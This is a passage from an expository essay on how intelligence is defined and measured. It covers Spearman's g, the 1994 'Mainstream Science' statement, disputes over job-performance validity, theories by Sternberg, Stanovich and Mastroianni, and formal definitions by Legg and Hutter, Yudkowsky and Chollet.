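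score on test *i* = (loading of test *i* × *g*) + specific part of test *i*

Here *g* is a person's standing on the common factor, and it's the same whichever test she takes. The loading is how strongly scores on a particular test depend on *g*. The specific part covers everything else that affects her score, such as a knack for that kind of question or luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other.

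Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test has a loading of 0.6, and all scores and *g* have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two tests is then the average, over everyone, of one score multiplied by the other. Any product that involves a specific part averages zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.6 × the average of *g* squared. The average of *g* squared is 1, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.48.

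The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that *g* explains, here 64 percent for vocabulary and 36 percent for puzzles. Spearman calculated this share for his own subjects, after correcting for measurement error, and got 84 percent for French, 74 percent for mathematics and 49 percent for music.

The model makes testable predictions. If it is right, classics should correlate more strongly than English with every other subject, and always by the same ratio, because the other subject's loading cancels out. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.24 for French and music, 1.22 for pitch, but only 1.09 for mathematics. That is a fairly good fit for such a small school.

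One factor does not fully explain the correlation between very similar tests. Spearman compared two Latin papers with two French ones and found that what the Latin papers had in common was only 74 percent the same as what the French papers had in common. So about a quarter of it was specific to Latin. If the vocabulary test in the example were paired with a reading test that had a loading of 0.6, the two might correlate at 0.60 instead of the 0.48 expected from *g* alone, because both also draw on skill with words.

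Psychologists deal with this by arranging abilities in levels. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or mentally rotating a shape, are at the bottom. Narrow abilities that correlate with each other form broad abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability. The broad abilities correlate too, and *g* is what they have in common. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), there is wide consensus on a hierarchy with *g* at the top, and the more specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of how people's lives go. Two people with the same IQ can therefore have quite different strengths.

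### The 1994 statement

Correlations between test scores show that the tests share something, but not that it should be called "intelligence". *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) is the best-known argument that it should. It appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* during a public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted its 25 conclusions for other experts to sign. Some concerned average IQ differences between racial groups and left open a genetic explanation, which mainstream scientists now reject. The paper's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on those conclusions.

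The signatories listed reasoning, planning and the other abilities that Legg and Hutter cited, and also described intelligence as a broad capability for "'catching on,' 'making sense' of things, or 'figuring out' what to do." They said it is more than book learning or a talent for taking tests.

The signatories' definition doesn't mention getting what one wants. They also said the tests don't measure creativity, character or personality, and that a high IQ doesn't guarantee success. In their view, intelligence makes success more likely, so how much more likely is a question for research.

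Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. 100 replied by the deadline, and 52 of them signed. Of the 48 who refused, 11 said they didn't know enough and seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream. Others disliked the wording or the newspaper, or feared for their funding. Only four gave as their main reason that they rejected the statement's conception of intelligence, though ten gave no explanation. Gottfredson chose whom to invite, so the replies are not a poll of the profession. They are good evidence that the concept of general intelligence was respectable among specialists, and weaker evidence that specialists agreed about it.

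### What the scores predict

The signatories thought IQ was probably more strongly related to important life outcomes than any other single trait psychologists can measure. They called the relation very strong for education and military training, moderate for social competence and modest for obeying the law. They also thought a high IQ helps more when a situation is new, ambiguous or changing, so it matters a good deal in management and less in unskilled work.

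Researchers have argued most about job performance. The usual figure for its correlation with test scores was 0.51, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, traced it to US Employment Service data comparing workers' aptitude test scores with their supervisors' ratings. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation was 0.28 before two corrections raised it to 0.51.

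The first correction is for the ratings, which are a poor record of how well someone works and so lower the correlation with test scores. If two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60, dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36 as the estimated correlation with perfect ratings. Spearman devised this method in 1904, and it must be used with care. When he used it to estimate the true correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination, he got 1.01, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He took the true value to be 1 and concluded that the two were the same thing, but a sample of a few dozen schoolchildren was weak evidence for that.

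The second correction is for range restriction. Suppose a firm hires only people who do well on a test. Its staff will all have similar scores, so the scores can't explain much of the difference between good and bad workers, even if the firm was right to turn the others away. To estimate how well the test would predict performance among all applicants, researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Here the adjustment raised it by 42 percent, from 0.36 to 0.51.

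Sackett and colleagues objected to this second step. The employers had not seen the test scores when they hired these workers, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through the other methods they used. To narrow it as much as the correction assumed, those methods would have had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the test. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find for any common method was about 0.50, which would hardly narrow the range at all. They dropped the correction, added later American and European data, and arrived at 0.31.

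In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain that the mistake was widespread. Researchers worked out the correction from studies that tested applicants, then applied it to studies that tested existing employees, which made up about 80 percent of the total. Some designers of selection tests were relieved, because they had never been able to match the older figures in their own firms.

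The estimate has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) uses only data from this century and puts the correlation at 0.22. If we assume bell curves, as we did for happiness, the three estimates compare like this:

| Correlation | Variance in job performance explained | Pairs in 100 where the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
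| 0.51 | 26% | 67 |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60 |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57 |

Several psychologists have defended the higher figure. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), argues that employers select for ability whether or not they use a test, because they consider education and interviews, which are both related to ability, and that people drift towards jobs that suit their ability. He adds that 0.51 was an estimate for jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues combined jobs of all kinds. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), object that the case against the correction is conceptual and that such an important challenge needs empirical evidence.

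Sackett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about hiring, because a large correction needs a good estimate of how much the range has narrowed, and most of these studies don't have one. But Kulikowski's point about people drifting towards suitable jobs matters more for the puzzle about happiness than for an employer. An employer only wants to compare the people who applied. To know how much ability helps people in general, we also have to count the advantage of being able to become a surgeon.

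The answer also depends on how researchers measure performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army study, Project A, in which general ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency but at only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, both corrected for range restriction. A rating may reflect whether a soldier is punctual and pleasant to work with as well as whether he knows his job. High scorers may be considerably better at the work but rated only slightly higher.

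The dispute continues. In September 2025, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues) reaffirmed the case for using the tests in hiring and admissions. But even the lower estimates help with the puzzle. If the correlation between ability and job performance is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, it would be odd to expect a larger one between ability and happiness, which depends on much besides work.

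### Goals that the examiner sets

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, a mental test sets everyone the same goal. The examiner decides what counts as a right answer, and the test-taker is supposed to want as many right answers as possible. Nobody taking an IQ test has to decide what is worth doing or when she has done enough of it.

The person taking the test does have to adopt the examiner's goal, however. A bored boy who would rather look out of the window than finish a puzzle gets a low score, though he may be getting what he wants. Spearman saw this happen. At the village school he offered a small prize to make the children pay attention, and had to take "energetic measures" to stop them copying. At the preparatory school he once tested how well the boys could tell shades and weights apart after the masters had left the room. Some were very zealous and others visibly indifferent, and he thought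 the session had mostly shown the effect of goodwill.

Psychologists have since studied this by paying people for right answers. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and her colleagues pooled such experiments and concluded that payment raised scores, especially among people who had scored low without it. Critics have replied that some of the largest effects came from a researcher whose other work turned out to be fraudulent, and that the effect is much smaller without his data. Effort probably makes some difference, and this is probably a bigger problem for tests that don't matter to the person taking them than for an entrance exam.

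Effort could distort the predictions as well as the scores. Someone who tries hard at a dull test may also try hard at school and at work, so part of the correlation between IQ and success may be due to conscientiousness. Effort could even contribute to *g*. If the same children try hard on every test, scores on different tests will be correlated for that reason alone, and the one-factor model can't show whether the common factor is ability or willingness to make an effort.

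### What g might be

Spearman came to believe that *g* was a real thing in the mind. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought it tapped into "mental energy", though he had trouble defining what it measured or how it worked. On this view, people differ in one resource that they use for every mental task, and this resource causes the correlations. In 1904 he had been more careful, attributing the correlations to a common function "or group of Functions".

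Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the correlations don't require a single cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and being good at one has no connection with being good at any other. A vocabulary test draws on 64 of them and a puzzle test on 36, with both sets chosen at random. On average, the tests will share about 23 processes. If each score is the sum of a person's strengths in the processes involved, the correlation between the scores is the number shared divided by the square root of 64 × 36, which is 23 divided by 48, or about 0.48.

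The one-factor model gave the same result with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. A psychologist who saw only the test scores could not tell which account was true, even though Thomson's involves no general ability, only tests that overlap.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, in which abilities strengthen each other as a child grows up. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches her more words and helps her follow instructions in mathematics. Suppose two abilities start out uncorrelated, and each ends up at its own starting level plus a quarter of the other's. Their correlation will then be about 0.47. If this explanation is right, *g* results from development rather than causing it.

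Employers and schools can mostly ignore why mental abilities go together, because a test score predicts equally well whatever the reason. The reason does matter to people who want to raise ability. If abilities strengthen each other, teaching a child to read well might improve many other abilities, but if they all depend on a single resource, practice at reading might improve only reading.

Whether *g* is a single resource also affects what we can infer about goals that no test includes. If it is, a high scorer can apply it to a failing marriage or a choice of career as readily as to a puzzle. If Thomson was right, her advantage depends on how many of the processes that the tests sample also help with those problems. Very few might, in which case her IQ would be poor evidence of how well she will handle them.

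## Intelligence as more than tests measure: rationality, practical success and wisdom

If IQ does little to predict how someone will handle a failing marriage, people who handle one well presumably rely on something that IQ tests miss. Psychologists who hold the broader-competence view have tried to identify it. Robert Sternberg thinks it is mostly creative and practical ability, and he counts both as intelligence. Keith Stanovich calls it rationality and thinks a person can be very intelligent without having much of it. Adam Mastroianni calls it skill at solving poorly defined problems and thinks happy people are the ones who have it.

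### Success by one's own standards

According to Scientific American, Sternberg never forgot the low IQ score he got as a child. In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2005), he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's society and culture. People do this by using their strengths and correcting or compensating for their weaknesses. They can adapt to their surroundings, change them or leave. A woman with a difficult boss, for example, might learn to humour him, persuade him to behave better or find another job.

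This is an optimisation definition, though Sternberg also expects people to choose worthwhile goals, and *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019) includes formulating goals in the definition. He thinks there are many ways to succeed even within one profession. One lawyer may succeed by writing airtight arguments without ever appearing in court, while another is a weaker analyst but has a commanding presence. Conventional tests mostly measure memory and analysis, so they would underrate the second lawyer.

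Sternberg's Rainbow Project examined whether broader tests predict college grades better than the SAT, the main American admissions test. He and his colleagues tested 1,013 students at eight four-year colleges, five two-year colleges and two high schools. As Sternberg (2015) explains in *Successful intelligence*, they analysed only the 793 college students' results, because the high-school students had no college grades yet.

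For analytical ability, the researchers used SAT scores and questions such as completing a series of numbers. For creative ability, students captioned cartoons, told stories based on collages and wrote stories with titles like "The Octopus's Sneakers". Trained raters judged these for novelty and quality. For practical ability, students watched short films about awkward situations and considered how to respond. In one film, a student asks a professor for a letter of recommendation and gradually realises that the professor has no idea who he is. The researchers used multiple-choice questions for all three abilities.

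Adding the Rainbow tests to the SAT roughly doubled the share of variance in first-year grades that the researchers could explain. That is a large gain, though doubling the variance explained raises a correlation by only about 41 percent. According to *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, SAT scores correlated with college grades at 0.367 in a large study, which means they explained about 13 percent of the variance. Doubling that share would raise the correlation to about 0.52. The Rainbow tests also showed smaller differences between ethnic groups than the SAT did.

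But colleges see high-school grades as well as SAT scores, and in the Rainbow data grades were the only standard measure that contributed independently to the prediction. Sternberg reports that the new tests also improved on the SAT and high-school grades combined, but the doubling refers only to the SAT. Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues (2012) note in *WICS* that each student took only some of the tests because the full set took between two and four hours. An equation that includes many tests also tends to fit the students it was based on better than it would fit new ones.

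The researchers hoped to find separate analytical, creative and practical abilities. The tests did fall into three groups, but one consisted of all the multiple-choice questions, whatever ability they were meant to measure. Sternberg concludes that the format of a test matters a great deal and that testers should use several formats. But the data also fit the explanation a defender of *g* could give, that the multiple-choice questions all measured *g* and the creative tasks went together because they all involved making something up for a rater.

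Rainbow also didn't test Sternberg's definition, because it measured success by grades, which are the college's standard rather than the student's. A student who came to college to play football and meet a husband, and did both, would count as a failure if she got Cs. To test the definition, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted from life and find out years later whether they had got it.

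### Practical intelligence and its critics

Sternberg's evidence about working life comes from tests of tacit knowledge, the knowledge people need to do well in a particular setting but that nobody explicitly teaches them. In one question, a shop has too many cheap photocopiers in stock, and test-takers rate several ways of selling them. In another test, they try to sell advertising space by telephone to an examiner who keeps raising objections.

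Sternberg reports that scores on tacit-knowledge tests for different occupations, such as academic and manager, correlate with each other at about 0.5. The scores don't correlate with those on conventional intelligence tests, but predict job performance at least as well. He concludes that both kinds of test measure something only fairly general.

Linda Gottfredson, who drafted the 1994 statement on intelligence, replied to a book in which Sternberg and his colleagues made these claims. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), she argues that their evidence "collapses" under close examination. She says Sternberg and his colleagues studied what tacit knowledge correlates with in only five occupations, usually documented the studies poorly, and reported the results selectively. She adds that, whatever they found, studies like these could not have shown that *g* isn't the only highly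 general mental ability.

Her last point seems right. A test about selling photocopiers may predict who sells a lot of photocopiers simply because people who know a job do it better. To show that a general practical ability exists, Sternberg would need to find that people who are good at one practical thing are good at many unrelated ones. The correlation of 0.5 between occupations is some evidence for this. But in his own study of 562 people in the military, tacit knowledge about military leadership predicted how others rated them as leaders, while tacit knowledge about management did not. This looks more like knowledge of a particular job than a general ability. Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and so has an interest in the matter, makes the related objection that practical intelligence is supposed to be both specific to a context and applicable across contexts.

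Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on how to recognise herbal medicines, where they come from, what they treat and how much to take. The children used this knowledge about once a week to treat themselves or others. Their scores did not correlate with their scores on an abstract reasoning test, and children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. Anthropologists on the team thought this was because families wanted different things for their children. Many expected their children to farm and saw little use in formal schooling, so they taught them local knowledge instead.

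Spearman found no such trade-off between Latin and arithmetic, though one might have expected it. The trade-off among these children shows that a vocabulary test can badly underrate a child who has spent her time learning something else. But it is weaker evidence for a separate practical ability, because the anthropologists explain it by how the children spent their time, and that explanation would work equally well if the children all had the same ability.

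The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Elena Grigorenko and colleagues, including Sternberg, accept that there is solid evidence that conventional tests predict performance in a variety of situations, and they do not want to replace those tests with practical ones. The two sides still disagree about how much the practical tests add.

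### Rationality as a separate trait

Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, agrees that conventional tests miss something important but doesn't want to call it intelligence. He uses "intelligence" for what the tests measure and "rationality" for having sound beliefs and fitting goals and acting effectively on them. One part of this, instrumental rationality, is choosing effective means to whatever ends one already has. Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2016) describes IQ tests as incomplete measures of how well people think because they leave out rationality. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded some of the work, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West want a separate test for rationality rather than a better IQ test.

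Stanovich can therefore accept premise 2 of the argument about happiness, that IQ tests measure intelligence, and reject premise 1, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. On his view, an intelligent person may fail to get what she wants because she isn't rational enough.

Clever people can be irrational because thinking is hard work, and most people avoid it when an easy answer is available. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Nearly all of them could have checked their answer if they had thought it necessary. People taking an IQ test know that they should concentrate, but nobody tells them to think as hard when they choose a mortgage or a partner.

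Stanovich and West have looked for biases that high scorers share with everyone else. Myside bias is a tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. As the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports, university students with higher IQs were no less prone to it than students with lower ones. Other biases that proved largely independent of intelligence include:

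- framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently
- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate
- base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something is to begin with.

These results come from experiments in which each person saw only one version of the problem. For example, a researcher might tell half the students that 90 percent of patients survive an operation and the other half that 10 percent die, then check whether the wording affected high scorers as much as low scorers. A student who saw both versions might notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently, and a clever student would probably notice sooner. Surgeons usually describe an operation in only one way, so the one-version experiments are probably closer to real life.

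However, university students have a narrower range of IQs than the general population, which lowers correlations. A student's answer to a single question is also an unreliable measure of how biased that student is.

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many such tasks into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), presented in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. Ritchie (2017), who reviewed the book, counts 20 subtests in the full version, covering anchoring, probability and questions like the one about the bat and ball. The total score correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.7.

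Critics take this to mean that rationality and intelligence overlap heavily and that the CART is partly another intelligence test. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, explain that one might expect this overlap because psychologists define fluid intelligence as the ability to solve novel problems by reasoning, and the problems in rationality tests are usually new to test takers.

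Single biases are only weakly related to intelligence, while the total is strongly related to it, because the total adds up many unreliable measures. Adding them mostly averages out whatever is peculiar to each subtest, including luck, and leaves what they share. For example, if 20 subtests each correlated with IQ at only 0.3, and with each other at 0.15, their total would correlate with IQ at 0.68.

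Even so, with a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of the people who are above average in intelligence would be below average in rationality, assuming both follow bell curves. The subtests also seem to have something in common besides intelligence. According to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient* (2017), a short test of only probability and scientific reasoning correlated at 0.79 with the other subtests, and it remained a significant predictor alongside cognitive ability and open-minded thinking. The common element could be rationality, but it could also be a good education, since schools and universities teach probability and scientific method.

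The overlap between intelligence and rationality makes it harder for Stanovich to explain why clever people aren't happier. Suppose that rationality correlates with happiness at 0.3, and that intelligence affects happiness only through rationality. Intelligence would then correlate with happiness at 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, but Veenhoven and Choi found no correlation. So either rationality does much less for happiness than this, or clever people have some disadvantage that cancels out the benefit. If rationality correlates with happiness at only 0.1, the correlation for intelligence would be 0.07, which is small enough for researchers to miss, but then rationality would also contribute little to happiness.

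### Well-defined and poorly defined problems

Mastroianni accepts Spearman's correlations but not the conclusion that one ability helps with every kind of problem. In Experimental History, he argues that French and mathematics only look like different kinds of problem. Both are well-defined, which he explains with four marks. Here they are applied to a question from a geometry test and to the problem of living a life one likes:

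| Mark of a well-defined problem | Finding the area of a trapezium | Living a life one likes |
|---|---|---|
| The relationships between the variables are stable | The formula is the same for everyone | What makes one person happy makes another miserable |
| People agree on what the problem is and when someone has solved it | The answer is right or wrong | Nobody else can be sure that a person is happy, and she may not be sure herself |
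| The relevant information and possible actions have clear limits | A few lengths are enough | Almost anything she does could matter |
| The problem is repeatable | The same method works next time | What worked at 21 may not work at 31 |

Standardised tests have to use well-defined problems because the examiner needs indisputable answers. Gignac and Szodorai's operational definition of intelligence includes the same requirement. If getting a child to stop crying or choosing between dentistry and dancing requires a quite different skill, no ordinary test would measure it, however many subjects it covered. The correlations between tests would be real, but they would not be evidence about the other skill.

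Mastroianni prefers this division to theories that list eight or so intelligences. People who do well on one of those supposed intelligences tend to do well on the others, and the lists don't explain why. His division is meant to explain both why test scores correlate with each other and why they aren't linked to happiness.

He supports this partly with examples of clever people who behave very foolishly. The chess champion Bobby Fischer praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Christopher Langan, who gets extraordinary scores on IQ tests, believes that the 9/11 attacks were meant to distract people from his theories. Mastroianni compares this to finding that people who got full marks in a mathematics test think that two plus two is 19. The examples show that a high IQ doesn't guarantee good sense, which hardly anyone disputes. To show that IQ and good sense are unrelated, we would have to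 know how many people with ordinary IQs hold equally strange beliefs, and those people are much less likely to become famous for their beliefs.

He also argues that people have eradicated smallpox, landed on the moon and gained about 15 IQ points in a generation without becoming happier. One reader from a middle-income country replied that his generation would report being much happier than their grandparents, who were very poor and desperate.

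A more serious difficulty for Mastroianni's view is that IQ does seem to help with poorly defined problems. A manager who has to work out why her best employee is unhappy has no formula, complete list of options or answer sheet. If Mastroianni is right, IQ should matter least in jobs like hers. The 1994 statement says the opposite, that a high IQ helps more when a situation is ambiguous or changing. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) go further and argue that the ability to solve problems is the essence of intelligence.

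Psychologists have also tested people on complex simulations, such as running an imaginary factory whose rules they have to discover. Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled these studies in 2015 and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between performance and intelligence. Mastroianni could fairly answer that the simulations, though messier than a geometry question, still have fixed rules and an agreed score.

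His own example of the moon landing suggests that the two skills are connected. For most of history, nobody knew that the moon was a large rock, so nobody could have said what landing on it would involve. People gradually worked this out, and the problem became well-defined. Much of scientists' work is turning vague questions into precise ones, and the abilities that IQ tests measure probably help with that.

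### Looking for the second skill

Mastroianni says there is no test for skill at poorly defined problems. He suggests that one way to find people who have it is to look for people who feel good about their lives. But then he can't also use the skill to explain who feels good about their life. He says clever people aren't happier because they are no better at poorly defined problems, but part of his evidence that they are no better is that they aren't happier.

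A reader made a similar point in the comments, that for all anyone knew the two skills might be highly correlated. In what seems to be his reply, Mastroianni argues that the lack of a link between IQ and happiness is itself evidence. If IQ measured a general ability to solve problems, people with high scores should be better at paying bills and pleasing people, and their lives should be measurably better. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that IQ measures everything one needs to live well. But it doesn't favour a skill that IQ tests miss over other explanations, such as happiness depending mostly on temperament or people having other goals. To choose between these, someone would have to measure the skill without asking how happy people are, and then see whether those who have it are happier.

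The study closest to such a test is *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues. They gave a random sample of Americans descriptions of social conflicts and asked how each would develop and why. Raters scored the answers for wise reasoning, which meant considering the conflict from several points of view, recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, expecting things to change and looking for a compromise. The researchers measured intelligence and well-being separately.

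Grossmann and colleagues found that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had fewer unpleasant feelings, got on better with others and tended to live longer. The link between wise reasoning and well-being remained after they controlled for social and economic circumstances, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

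This is much better evidence for the broader-competence view than a list of foolish geniuses, because the raters could score an answer without knowing whether the person who gave it was happy. The direction of causation is still unclear, since contented people may find it easier to be generous to both sides of a quarrel. The participants were also commenting on other people's conflicts, and Grossmann and Ethan Kross later found that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own. Settling conflicts is also only one kind of poorly defined problem, and someone who is wise about quarrels may be bad at choosing a career.

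Emotional intelligence covers recognising, understanding and managing emotions in oneself and others. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Nicolás Sánchez-Álvarez and colleagues found that it correlated with well-being at 0.32 overall. That is far higher than anyone has found for IQ, but the correlation varied a good deal with the measure. It was highest, at 0.38, for questionnaires that mix questions about ability with questions about personality, and was 0.22 for tests in which people had to solve emotional problems.

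The questionnaires are circular in the same way as Mastroianni's explanation. One of the best known counts happiness, optimism and self-esteem as part of emotional intelligence, so high scorers are almost bound to be happier. The correlation of 0.22 is therefore more informative. It accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in well-being, which is modest but probably not negligible.

Ability tests have a different problem, because it is hard to decide which answers are right. If a question asks how a man should calm an angry friend, there is no fact to look up, so testers usually go by what experts or most people say, as Mastroianni's second mark would lead us to expect. Yet scores on these tests correlate with scores on ordinary mental tests. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues found that emotional intelligence fits into the usual hierarchy as another broad ability under *g*, alongside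 verbal and spatial ability. So some of the abilities that standard tests leave out may be related to those they include, and people who are good at one will tend to be somewhat better than average at the other.

### A prediction about AI

Mastroianni's distinction also led him to predict that AI would eventually outperform people at any well-defined problem, but he wrote that "for poorly defined problems, AI is hopeless". He reasoned that people have to give an AI data to learn from, and they can't choose the data without first defining the problem. The obvious examples of AI at the time were GPT-3, which produced text, and DALL-E 2, which produced pictures. He argued that GPT-3 doesn't really write film scripts, because it only predicts which words come next, which is a well-defined problem.

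This argument infers too much about what a system can do from how it learned. Natural selection has a very simple criterion, favouring whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced the grandmother whom Mastroianni admires for raising a loving family and carrying on through tragedy. A well-defined training task might likewise produce abilities useful for poorly defined problems, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

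A reader suggested that AI might be good at turning poorly defined problems into well-defined ones. Mastroianni apparently replied that an AI could find new chess moves but wouldn't tell a scientist that he had "the wrong paradigm". Research is a good place to test this, since a researcher has to decide what to try and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

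This fits Mastroianni's distinction fairly well, as the agents succeeded at the part of the work that was easier to define. It gives less support to the word "hopeless", because two case studies can't show what AI will never do, and human researchers also have much of their work rejected. The agents' failure also doesn't show that people use a separate skill for such problems, since open-ended research might just be harder.

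## Cases on which the definitions disagree

If people who are good at getting what they want also do well on mental tests, the two definitions will mostly count the same people as intelligent. The difference matters when someone does well by one measure and poorly by the other. The table compares the definitions feature by feature. Legg and Hutter have a separate column from Yudkowsky because they disagree with him about whose goals count.

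| | Legg and Hutter | Yudkowsky | Psychometric definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a researcher measures | Reward collected across many environments | How few possible outcomes are as good as the one reached | Answers to test questions |
| Who sets the goal | Whoever designs the environments | The agent | The examiner |
| Scale | Absolute, once someone has chosen a reference machine | Absolute, once someone has decided how to count outcomes | Relative to a human population |
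| Does it apply beyond humans? | Yes, to anything that acts and receives rewards | Yes, to anything whose behaviour a ranking helps to predict | Not without new tests |
| Do resources count? | No | Yes, though nobody has a good way to count them | Everyone gets the same time and materials |

Someone taking an ordinary IQ test must understand the instructions, cooperate and be able to answer. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that this rules out cats, dogs and babies. We also can't treat the ability to take the test as a minimum level of intelligence, because a person who can't communicate may be more intelligent than someone who takes the test and does badly.

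José Hernández-Orallo, who built the C-Test, and his colleagues have proposed a field called universal psychometrics to avoid such problems. They want tests that would work for any person, animal or machine, for instance by offering rewards instead of instructions. Such tests would keep many of the psychologists' methods but need an absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's, because no sensible reference population includes octopuses, chatbots and schoolchildren together.

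### Five cases

A woman with an IQ of 140 wants a quiet job and a garden, and has both. By the psychometric definition she is very intelligent. Measured in Yudkowsky's bits she scores low, as Anna did, because so many possible lives would have suited her. She would also score low on Legg and Hutter's formula if the rewards were for money or promotion, because an agent that doesn't care to collect rewards gets the same score as one that can't.

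Supporters of the optimisation definition would probably reply that it concerns ability, and that she could get much more if she wanted it. This is plausible, but like Anna she hasn't tried for anything difficult, so the main evidence for it is her test score.

Suppose a rich heir with average IQ scores gets whatever he wants. The psychometric definition makes him average. He seems brilliant if we look only at outcomes, but Hanson and Yudkowsky both think we have to allow for his money, so we should compare him with people who are equally rich. If he mostly wants houses and boats, they could get those too, and he is average again. But if he also has a happy marriage and loyal friends, and runs a charity that works unusually well, he has done what most rich people don't manage. The optimisation definition would credit him with an ability that his IQ doesn't show, and Sternberg would probably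 agree.

A brilliant mathematician who can move only her eyes presents the opposite problem. With suitable equipment she can get a very high score on a test, though she may be unable to do most of what she wants. Poverty could limit her in much the same way. Yudkowsky allows for this in passing in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he would not call something very intelligent if it couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". So we should ask what the mathematician would achieve if she had working hands.

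That seems fair, but it's hard to know where to stop. If we imagine her with hands, we should presumably imagine her with enough money too, and perhaps good health, energy and confidence. If we supply everything except the ability to reason, the optimisation definition is very close to the psychometric one. If we supply only the hands, we may have to call her less intelligent because she is tired or depressed.

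*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) criticises Legg and Hutter's definition for assuming a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. The boundary is easy to draw for a chess program, but a person's body, bank account and even temperament could each count as part of the agent or part of the environment.

Natural selection has no mind to test, so it gets no score under the psychometric definition. Under an optimisation definition it has some intelligence, because it produces eyes and wings, which are extremely rare among the possible arrangements of matter. Yudkowsky describes it as creeping along a slope in small steps, where a human would work out the shape of the slope and jump. He also wants to take into account the billions of years it has had, which lowers its score, but not to zero.

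Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that evolution, markets and companies fit the widely accepted definitions, and that people refuse to call them intelligent only because they are not human enough. Chen considers definitions that include such things too broad, since a virus that can infect several species would also qualify as adaptable. Chen's view surely better describes how people use the word. Putting evolution and engineers in the same category may still help someone who wants to explain where improbable designs come from.

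Finally, suppose a boy could solve nearly every item on a test but answers at random because he wants to go home. If intelligence is what the tests test, he has very little. Most psychologists would say instead that they infer ability from scores, and that here the inference failed. He earns few rewards under Legg and Hutter's formula if the rewards are for right answers. Like the bored boy who preferred to look out of the window, he has done well by his own ranking, so he is in much the same position as the woman with the garden. In both cases, a researcher who has recorded what someone did needs to know how hard they were trying before concluding anything about what they could do.

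### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to combine the two approaches. He noticed that Legg and Hutter's sentence contains two ideas, skill ("achieve goals") and generality ("in a wide range of environments"). He thinks skill is poor evidence of intelligence because a system can get skill from enough practice or built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

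We don't usually worry about this with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it brilliantly must have been able to learn it, and can probably learn other things. A chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task contributes roughly this much to the score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

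Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice is also good enough in the real test, and higher if the learner has to cope with things that practice didn't cover. Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the learner had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the learner received while learning. The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it and averages over tasks.

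Suppose two programs reach the same level of skill, which we can call 1, at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Each began with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needed experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The second needed experience of 1.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. Experience can exceed 1 because information counts again each time a slow learner needs it repeated. The programs play equally well, but by this measure the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

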